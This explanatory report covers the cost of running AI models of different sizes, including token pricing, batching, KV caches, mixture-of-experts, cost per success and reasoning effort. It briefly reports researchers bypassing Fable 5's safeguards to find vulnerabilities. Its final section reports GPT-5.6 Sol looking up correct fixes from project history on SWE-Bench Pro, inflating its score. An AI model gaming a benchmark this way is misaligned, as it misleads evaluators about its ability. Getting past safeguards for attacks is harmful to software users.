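# The cost of running AI models of different sizes, and why cheap models can match the strongest ones on narrow capabilities

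## Models, tokens and tiers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents" that write software, search through documents or look for security flaws with little human supervision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually sell a range of models, from strong and expensive to faster and cheaper, and the price of processing the same amount of text can differ by a factor of ten or more between the top and bottom of the range. The expensive model is plainly better for a lot of difficult work, but a cheap one gives equally good results on some well-defined tasks.

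### Tokens and parameters

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text that each have a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these chunks and replaces each one with its number. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a tutorial for customers, splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." in three ways. One token per character makes 20 tokens, which is slow and expensive to process. One token per word makes only 4, counting the full stop, but the vocabulary then needs an entry for every rare word. The usual compromise makes 5, because it splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer" and leaves the common words whole.

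OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the model and the text. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters per token for Claude, and a web address uses more tokens than an ordinary sentence of the same length because it breaks into unusual fragments. Developers quote prices per million tokens, but a million tokens may hold somewhat more text on one company's model than on another's.

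To write an answer, a model runs the tokens it has so far through a long series of calculations, picks the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A 500-token reply takes about 500 rounds. The calculations are governed by numbers called parameters, most of which are "weights", the strengths of the connections between the network's units. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion.

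Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token, or about one in eighteen. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and the amount of arithmetic per token depends mostly on their number rather than on the total.

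### Paying once for training and every time for inference

Parameters get their values during training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers.

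Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The parameters no longer change, but every question from every customer occupies chips and uses electricity again. A simple sum therefore describes what a model costs its developer over its life:

lifetime cost = training cost + (inference cost per token × number of tokens produced)

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses this sum to compare a large model with a smaller one of equal quality. Usually the developer has trained the small model for longer to match the large one, so it costs more to train but less to run. The extra training cost divided by the saving per token gives the number of output tokens at which the two models cost the same overall. For example, using invented figures, if the extra training costs $20 million and saves $2 per million tokens, the small model is cheaper overall after 10 trillion tokens.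 Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a strong commercial reason to make small models as capable as they can. The calculation assumes equal quality, though, and only tests can show whether a small model can reach it on a particular task.

Training and inference are both large costs in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, used figures reported by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training computation in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. It calculated the inference figure indirectly, from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

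"Paid for once" also needs some qualification, because a developer runs many experiments before the final training run that produces a named model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* argues that these final runs account for less than half of what companies spend on computation for research and development. The rest is still a fixed cost, in that it does not grow with the number of questions customers ask.

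### Hosted models and open weights

Most customers of the leading American developers never have a copy of the model they use. They use it through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program can send requests to another. With an API, the customer's software sends text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receives the output. The developer charges one price for input tokens, which the customer supplies, and a different, usually higher, price for output tokens, which the model generates. Many current models write intermediate steps before they answer. As OpenAI explains, customers pay for these reasoning tokens at the output rate even though they do not appear in the answer, so a two-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

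Under this arrangement the developer keeps control. It can watch for misuse, add a filter overnight, refuse a customer or switch the model off.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes its parameters for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues place these models towards one end of a spectrum that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Only that last kind is fully "open source", though people often use the term for all open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from the training without paying for it. Inference still costs money because it requires chips, which users without suitable hardware can rent from a cloud company.

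Publication is also irreversible. A hosting website can take a model down, which will put off casual users, but copies that people have saved or reposted stay in use. A government or company can withdraw a model offered only as a hosted service, but not one that people have downloaded. The original developer cannot make anyone install a safer version, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues count the same openness as a benefit for researchers, for people who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and for communities that could never afford to train a model themselves.

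### What a tier is

A tier is a model's place in the range of models a company sells. Anthropic, for example, sells four Claude models and states what each is for. The uses below come from its *Models overview*.

| Model | Suggested use | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The hardest reasoning, and agent work that runs for a long time | Frontier |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The default choice for most work, including long coding jobs | Mid-tier |
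| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Work that needs both speed and ability | Mid-tier |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Large volumes of quick jobs, such as sorting messages or extracting data | Small |

A million output tokens cost $40 from Fable 5.2 and as little as $0.50 from Haiku 5.5. Other developers have similar ranges. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports that developers have long sold smaller "flash" versions of their large models. Mills also describes a price war in September 2026, intensified by competition from open-weight developers, most of them Chinese.

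The name Claude Mythos 5 falls outside this scheme because it marks a difference in who may use the model and for what. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

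Outsiders mostly cannot check whether tiers such as Opus and Haiku correspond to fixed parameter counts. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. A cheap model probably has fewer active parameters than an expensive one from the same company, but the difference in price is weak evidence of how many fewer.

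The meaning of a tier name also changes over time, so "a Haiku-class model" means little without a version number and a date. Opus was Anthropic's flagship line until Fable arrived in June 2026. Within about two months the company had released Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. At the bottom of the range, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows Haiku 4.5 at a tenth of Fable 5's list price; its successor, Haiku 5.5, starts at an eightieth of Fable 5.2's. The number of lines isn't fixed either, and Anthropic advises programmers not to write software that assumes it is.

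### Benchmarks and harnesses

Claims that one model is as good as another usually rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In the scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its top model, the gap between two tiers varies with the task. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. On part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, the scores were 89.3% and 87.2%. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has two scoring methods, and each model leads on one of them. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, which a customer might well pay to have a whole project done but would find hard to justify for clicking through forms.

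In the same table, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1, the previous top-tier model, on thirteen of the fourteen benchmarks. On the fourteenth, the two scoring methods disagreed. For cybersecurity and protein design, the comparison is with Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 ran without its safeguards. The figures come from the seller, which also chose which tests to show, but they suggest how quickly frontier results can become available at a mid-tier price.

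Benchmarks have well-known weaknesses. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, which inflates scores, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in real work. Most models can be set to spend more or less effort on a question, and the scores on Anthropic's page do not all come from the same setting. On one of its cybersecurity benchmarks, each company's models faced different tasks, so readers cannot properly compare Anthropic's score with OpenAI's.

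A single benchmark match can also mislead. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That is a striking result for careful selection of training data, but "comparable" is a loose term. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Stanford's chart shows OLMo 3 at 78.1% and every other model above 91%.

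A harness is the software around a model that chooses its inputs, gives it tools, repeats its attempts and checks its output. Some researchers call it scaffolding. To search a large program for security flaws, a harness might split the program into files, ask the model to find mistakes in each file in turn, run any attack the model proposes against a test copy, and discard the attacks that fail. The harness thus makes many of the decisions about where to look and which of the model's suggestions to accept.

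If one model finds a flaw among thousands of files, and another finds it when given only the faulty file and a hint, their success is weak evidence that they are equally capable. It may show how much the harness helps, since someone who can build or borrow a good harness may be able to use a less capable model. A fair comparison gives both models the same harness and counts false alarms as well as successes.

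### The question for restrictions

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on it. The government was responding to a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, then tested older and cheaper models on the same material and found that all of them, down to Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If a model at a tenth of the price can do the same task, withdrawing the expensive model may do very little to prevent that task, because people can buy access to another model that does it or may already have one downloaded. But the expensive model may also be capable of other tasks that no cheap model can do, and withdrawing it would keep those out of reach, at least until the cheaper models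 catch up.

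## Price per token, and why larger models cost more

### List prices at the end of 2026

The table gives the list prices of input and output tokens for twelve hosted models. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* as of November 2026. The exception is Gemini 4 Carbon, which is listed at the price Google set from 1 December. The prices for Terra and Luna come from a slightly earlier version of OpenAI's list.

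| Model | Developer | Tier | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Frontier | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Frontier | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Frontier | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Frontier | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Mid-tier | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Mid-tier | $2.00 | $10.00 |
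| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Mid-tier | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Mid-tier | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Mid-tier | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Small | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Small | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The most expensive models here cost 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, and Anthropic and OpenAI each sell models across that whole range. Google's most expensive model in the table costs about eight times as much as its cheapest for output. Haiku's price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length it costs five times as much, which cuts the price gap between Haiku and Fable from 80 times to 16 times.

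Several of these prices are only weeks or months old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 for input and $50 for output, double the previous flagship's list price according to the technology company Yotta Labs (2026). On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, half the price of the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. OpenAI therefore raised its top price and cut its lower ones in the month of the price war that Mills described. For a while it listed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on the same page, with the older model at twice the price.

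The top prices fell in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost a fifth less than its predecessor, down from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. At the low end of Anthropic's range, Haiku 4.5 had cost $1 and $5, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5.

That tenfold drop in the price per token cuts the cost of processing the same text by only about eightfold. With Claude 4.7, Anthropic introduced a tokenizer that splits text into about 30% more tokens, so the same documents use more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, which predates the change.

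### What it costs to produce a token

Prices are what the seller chooses to charge. The cost underneath depends on the hardware, and simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of it.

To process each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs these models, might perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes a ten-thousandth of a second.

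Fetching the parameters takes much longer than the arithmetic. The weights are stored in memory beside the arithmetic units, and the chip can work on only a small part of them at a time, so it has to read all of them again at every step. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, its weights take up 100 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200 accelerator reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so each pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, some 200 times as long as the arithmetic for one token.

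If only one person is using the accelerator, each pass produces one token, so the output is 48 tokens a second. A million tokens then cost about $17 if the accelerator rents for $3 an hour.

Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle in this case, and providers put it to use by batching. The server collects requests from many users and runs them together, so that each weight, once read, serves every user in the batch. The cost is then

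cost per token = rent per second × (bytes read per pass ÷ reading speed) ÷ users in the batch

With 32 users, the accelerator still makes 48 passes a second, but each pass produces 32 tokens. The cost falls to about $0.54 per million tokens, and each user gets text at about the same speed as before.

A model with 5 billion parameters has a twentieth as much to read, so the accelerator makes 960 passes a second.

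| Cost per million output tokens | One user | 32 users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | $17.36 | $0.54 |
| 5 billion parameters | $0.87 | $0.03 |

This is the main reason larger models cost more to run. In this simple case, the cost is proportional to the number of parameters. But batching matters more than size in the table, where the large model with 32 users costs less per token than the small one with a single user. A company with a lot of traffic can therefore run a large model for less per token than a hobbyist pays to run a small one on a rented chip.

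Batching stops lowering the cost per token once about 200 users share a pass. At that point the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights, so adding users makes each pass slower. The 100-billion-parameter model then costs about $0.08 per million tokens on this hardware, and going lower requires a cheaper or faster chip, or a model that does less arithmetic per token.

### Stored context

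Memory usually runs out before the arithmetic does. To choose the next token, a model draws on the earlier tokens in the conversation through a mechanism called attention. For every earlier token, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each layer of the network. Recomputing them at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the server keeps them in memory. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size is

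bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at one byte. Each token of context then takes about 164 kilobytes, and a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes 0.8 GB. Unlike the weights, users cannot share this, because each has a different conversation. The accelerator has to read each user's cache at every step as well as the weights.

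For 32 users with 5,000 tokens each, the caches add 26 GB to the 100 GB of weights. Passes per second fall from 48 to 38, and the cost rises from $0.54 to about $0.68.

Longer conversations cost much more per token. An H200 holds 141 GB, which leaves 41 GB for caches after the weights are loaded. At 50,000 tokens per conversation, that is enough for only five users. The cost rises to about $4.90 per million tokens, seven times as much for the same model on the same chip.

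The cost gap between large and small models also narrows. Suppose the 5-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of the same design. Its weights leave 136 GB of memory free, enough for 41 users with 50,000 tokens each, and it costs about $0.59 per million tokens. That is about an eighth of the larger model's cost, compared with a twentieth in the simple calculation. The gap narrows because most of the data the chip reads is now the cache of stored conversation, which shrinks proportionally less than the weights do in a smaller model.

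Some price lists reflect this cost. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged twice the normal input rate and one and a half times the output rate for long prompts. Google applies the same surcharges to prompts above 200,000 tokens on its third-generation Pro model. It also charges for storing context between requests, at $4.50 per million tokens per hour for the Pro model and $0.50 for the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash (rising to $1 in January 2027). For comparison, a million tokens of context in the example would fill 164 GB of accelerator memory, which rents for about $3.50 an hour. The comparison is only rough, since a provider can move idle context to cheaper memory.

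Other sellers spread the cost of long prompts across all their customers. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one on its larger current models, and adds a surcharge for long prompts only on Haiku 5.5. Customers with short prompts are presumably paying for some of the memory that long prompts use.

### Mixture of experts

The example so far uses a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size, but the provider still has to keep all its parameters in memory because computing the next token may require any of them. The model described earlier, with 671 billion parameters of which 37 billion are active, does about 74 billion operations per token, while a dense model of that size would do 1,342 billion. Both need 671 GB for their weights at one byte per parameter, which in practice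 takes a machine with about eight accelerators.

The saving depends on how many users a provider serves at once. With a single user, the machine reads only the sub-networks, or experts, that the current token needs. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts. If each token picked 8 of 256 experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would need about 64% of the experts, and a batch of 128 would need about 98%. The machine would then read nearly the whole model at every step, as it does with a dense model.

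If eight accelerators of the kind above rent for $24 an hour, and we ignore the stored context, then with 256 users the mixture-of-experts model costs about $0.46 per million tokens and the dense model about $0.56. The dense model has already reached the limit of the machine's arithmetic, so adding users doesn't make it cheaper. The mixture-of-experts model keeps getting cheaper until the batch reaches about 3,800 users, when it costs about $0.03 per million tokens, an eighteenth of the dense model's cost.

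In practice the stored context would fill the memory long before then, so providers spread such models over many more machines to make room. The calculation still shows that the design most benefits companies with thousands of simultaneous users, which can run a model with a very large total size for almost the cost of a small one. Someone who downloads the same weights and runs them for a handful of people has to rent all that memory and leaves most of it idle.

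### Why output costs more than input

Every model in the table has a higher price per token for output than for input. One reason is that the whole prompt exists before the model starts work, so the server can process thousands of its tokens in one pass. It reads the weights once for all of them, and the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the pass runs. The model generates output tokens one at a time, so the server has to read the weights again for each one.

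In the example, the accelerator could process at most 10,000 input tokens a second, at a cost of about $0.08 per million tokens. Real systems run slower than their theoretical maximum, and at half that speed the cost would be about $0.17. Output for 32 users cost between $0.54 and $0.68 per million tokens, so an output token would cost between three and eight times as much as an input token.

Actual prices are in this range. For eleven of the twelve models in the table, the output price is exactly five times the input price. The exception is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at a little over eight times. These models surely differ in size, design and the length of their conversations with users, so their true cost ratios would differ too. A ratio of exactly five looks like a convention that makes bills easy to predict.

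### What the example leaves out

The example shows what drives the cost, but the dollar figures could easily be several times too high or too low for a real service.

Idle time is probably the largest cost this estimate omits. Demand varies over the day, and a provider needs enough chips for the busiest hour. If the accelerator does useful work 40% of the time, the $0.54 becomes $1.36. A service also needs ordinary servers, networks, engineers, customer support and misuse filters. Models too big for one chip spend part of every step passing data between chips. The $3 rent is a price, so it includes the chip owner's profit.

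Providers can also lower costs by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte, which halves the data read from memory but can make the model slightly worse. Another technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. When most of the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens each time its weights are read.

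None of this includes the cost of training either. A provider that charged only its serving cost would never earn back what the developer spent to make the model.

### From cost to price

List prices follow serving cost only loosely. In the table, Fable 5.2 has the same price as GPT-6.2 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, and Haiku 5.5 the same as GPT-6 Luna. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had the same price before November. Two companies that design their models separately are very unlikely to arrive at the same serving cost at three different levels. It is much more likely that they watch each other's prices and set their own to match.

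The same model can also have several prices. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $20 for customers who submit work in batches and wait for the results, and $80 in a faster mode. The fastest service, Ultrafast, costs $120, and OpenAI will double that price in March 2027. The highest price is now six times the lowest, and will be twelve times the lowest after the increase.

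Part of this difference reflects cost. A server that has to answer quickly cannot wait to fill a large batch, and splitting a model over more chips to speed it up adds communication between them. Work that can wait costs less to serve because the provider can run it at quiet times on chips that would otherwise be idle. OpenAI takes 30% off background jobs if it has two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it has eight. But when a developer has too few chips for everyone who wants the model, a higher price for fast service also allocates them to the customers who will pay most. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a surcharge comes from this scarcity rather than from higher costs.

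Promotions also affect prices. Until the end of November, Google gave customers half their spending on Gemini 4 Carbon back as credits, which brought its price down to $2 and $10. The price doubled on 1 December, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in the same way on 1 January 2027. All three companies also charge 10% more to process data in a particular region. The identical surcharge again suggests convention more than three separate calculations of cost.

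Caching has a larger effect on many bills. An agent, for example, resends its instructions and whole history to the model at each step. If the server has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it can skip most of the work of processing the prompt. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a small fraction of that price to read it back, so caching saves money after a single reuse. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5, reading 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens from the cache cuts the input charge from $0.20 to just under $0.05.

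Discounts on cached input differ between tiers. A million cached tokens cost $0.20 with both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, though Fable's normal input price is twice as high. Excluding the charge for storing text, a job with 2 million cached input tokens, 50,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.60 with Fable and $1.00 with Opus, if both use the same number of tokens, which they often won't. For long agent jobs, the cost gap between these two models can therefore be well below the factor of two in the price list. OpenAI's November price cut for Astra was also larger than the change in its standard price, which fell by a fifth, because the price of cached input fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40.

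The seller's margin is what remains of the price after serving costs. The 40% gross margin behind Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 implies that customers paid on average about $1.67 for every dollar of inference cost. That figure is an average over every product the company sold in a year of fast growth, so it doesn't give the margin on any one model. A company might well earn a lot on its best model while selling its cheapest at close to cost to win customers.

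Prices for open-weight models are probably a better guide to cost. Only Anthropic sets the price of Fable, but any cloud company can offer a model whose weights are published. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, which pushes the price towards the cost of serving. The hosts also have no training costs to recover. And because the parameter counts of these models are public, outsiders can compare price with size directly.

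A host's price is still an imperfect measure of its costs. A host may sell at a loss to attract business, or store the weights at lower precision than its competitors, which gives customers a slightly worse model under the same name. Hosts with little traffic process requests in smaller batches, which raises their cost per token. But a price that several independent companies sustain for months is decent evidence that serving the model costs no more than that.

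### What a price gap reveals about size and ability

A model's size can't be worked out from its price alone, because the estimate also depends on the provider's margin and batch size. Fable 5.2's output price, for example, is $40 per million tokens. If Anthropic's margin is 40%, a million tokens cost it $24, and with 32 users in a batch, the simple arithmetic above gives a model of about 4.4 trillion parameters, treating it as dense. If the margin is 80% and the batch holds only 8 users, the same price gives about 370 billion parameters, smaller by a factor of twelve.

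A low price is better evidence of a model's size than a high one, because it limits how large the model can be. A company can't serve a very large model at $0.50 per million output tokens without losing money on each request. On the example's hardware, the limit at that price is about 600 billion active parameters with a perfectly filled batch, and about 90 billion with 32 users. Haiku 5.5's price is therefore some evidence that it has fairly few active parameters, unless Anthropic is subsidising it, though its total size could be much larger. A high price doesn't set a minimum size, because a developer can charge $40 for a small model if it is good enough that people will pay that much.

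Price changes over time are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's price per million output tokens fell from $75 for Opus 4.1 to $25 for Opus 4.5 and $20 for Opus 5.5. The newer models may be smaller or run on better chips with larger batches, or the company may have accepted a lower margin as competition grew. Probably all of these played some part, but it's impossible to tell from prices alone how much each contributed.

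Price is also a poor guide to ability when the models come from different companies. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 leads Astra on seven of the ten tests where both models had the same tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% to Astra's 57.2%. Astra led on scientific research by agents, 68.1% to 58.7%. Anthropic chose the tests, so the count of seven may overstate Opus 5.5's advantage. But Anthropic's own top model also loses to a cheaper competitor in the same table. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%, although Fable 5.2 cost twice Carbon's full price.

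Within one company's current range, price roughly tracks ability, since few people would pay more for a model that is worse at everything than the company's cheaper one. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Opus 5.5 on nearly every test in that table. But the price gap is a poor guide to how much the models differ in ability. Fable costs twice as much per token whether it leads by a wide margin, as it does on a robotics simulation (64.9% to 39.4%), or by only two points, as it does at operating a computer.

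## Cost per task, and when many cheap attempts replace one dear one

A customer who wants a bug fixed pays for every token used, including those in failed attempts, and may also pay someone to check the result. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more per task than a higher-priced one if it writes at great length or is usually wrong.

### What one success costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and reliability in a single figure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, a success takes ten attempts on average, so the figure is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Their version has no separate term for checking. With one added, the formula is

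cost per success = (tokens used × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a small model costs $0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time. If checking is free, each success costs an average of $1.25 with the frontier model and $0.50 with the small one.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Frontier model, 80% success | Small model, 10% success | Small model, 2% success |
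|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $1.25 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| $10.00 | $13.75 | $100.50 | $502.50 |

If each check costs 20 cents, the frontier model becomes cheaper per success, because the small model needs ten checks per success and the frontier model needs 1.25. The small model is cheaper only when a check costs less than about 9 cents. At a 2% success rate, it costs twice as much as the frontier model even if checks are free. To break even, it needs a success rate of 4% with free checks and about 17% with 20-cent checks.

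The last row assumes that a person spends ten minutes checking each answer at $60 an hour. The token price then hardly matters, since even a free small model would come to $100 per success. So cheap models do best where a machine can check the answers, rather than on work like legal memos, which a lawyer has to read. A test suite can show whether a bug fix works, a proof checker can confirm a proof, and running a proposed attack on a test copy of a program shows whether the attack works.

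Erol and colleagues applied their measure to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per correct sum. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. But on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, a problem cost $15.33 on average with Llama-3.1-8B and only $2.03 with o3-mini, another reasoning model. These averages assume that a human expert takes over any problem the expert can solve for less than the model can. Most of the $15.33 is presumably the expert's fee, since the small model could solve so few of the problems. All these models are now obsolete, but the formula also applies to their successors.

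### Trying again

Anyone with a cheap model and a good checker can run the model many times and keep whatever passes. This is called repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and 44 give a 99% chance. If each attempt has a 2% chance, reaching a 90% chance takes 114 attempts. If the model can't succeed at all, no number of attempts is enough, and the cost per success is infinite.

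In the example with free checking, 22 attempts by the small model cost $1.10 if they all run at once. A user who can wait can instead check each answer before asking for the next and stop at the first good one, which takes about nine attempts on average and costs $0.45. Two attempts by the frontier model cost $2.00 and have a 96% chance of at least one success.

The weakest assumption here is that attempts are independent. A model picks its tokens with some randomness, so two attempts at the same task differ, but a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it the same way every time. An average success rate of 10% over many tasks could mean that the model has a 10% chance on each task, or that it always solves a tenth of them and always fails the rest, in which case repeated attempts don't help.

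Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the small model has a 20% chance on each of 50 tasks and no chance on another 50. Its average is still 10%, but up to 22 attempts per task solve only about 50 of the 100 tasks, compared with the 90 predicted by the formula with p = 10%. The user can't tell in advance which tasks the model can't solve, and pays for all 22 attempts on each of them. The cost per success rises to about $1.36, more than the frontier model's $1.25, still assuming that checking is free. Giving up after ten attempts lowers the cost per success to about $0.81, but solves only about 45 tasks.

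Repeated attempts also multiply the effect of a checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. With the frontier model, about 99% of accepted answers are right. With the small model, 69% are right if it succeeds on 10% of attempts, and only 29% if it succeeds on 2%. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise these shares, because the user stops once an answer is accepted. False alarms matter a lot when a cheap model searches a whole codebase for flaws, since most of the code has none.

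In *Large Language Monkeys*, an early study of repeated sampling from 2024, Brown and colleagues raised an open-weight model's success rate on a set of real software bugs from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from stronger models. In another early study that year, Snell and colleagues found that extra computation while answering could let a small model beat one about fourteen times its size, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Both results depended on the conditions above, and the software bugs came with tests for checking the answers.

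Later work has been less encouraging where no such check exists. One substitute is majority voting, where the model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. Another is self-refinement, where the model criticises and revises its own answer. Erol and colleagues found that the small gains in accuracy from these methods rarely justified the extra tokens. Voting does not help a model that is right 10% of the time if its most common answer is wrong. Developers have also built much of the extra computation into the models as reasoning, which customers can turn up or down.

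### Reasoning effort

Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer and how long they keep working. It changes the number of tokens but not the price per token. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Haiku, at each of its five effort settings, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort it took more than five minutes and 68,000 output tokens, and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. That ratio is nearly half the 80-fold difference in list price between Haiku and Fable.

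*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that when reasoning is switched on, hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer never sees, account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run. It also finds that higher reasoning settings often improve accuracy only slightly.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the effects of extra effort. It compares eight models at their various effort settings on competition mathematics, science questions and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the top setting.

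Longer reasoning at each step was only part of that increase. The model also took more steps at the top setting, averaging 28.4 instead of 14.7. An agent rereads its whole history at each step, so input charges alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

Turning reasoning off can also make a task more expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, averaged 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved at both settings. The run without reasoning cost more than four times as much. A little reasoning before each step evidently helped the model avoid many unnecessary steps.

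Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but some of that gain came from looking up the answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's stored history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the top setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at the top setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

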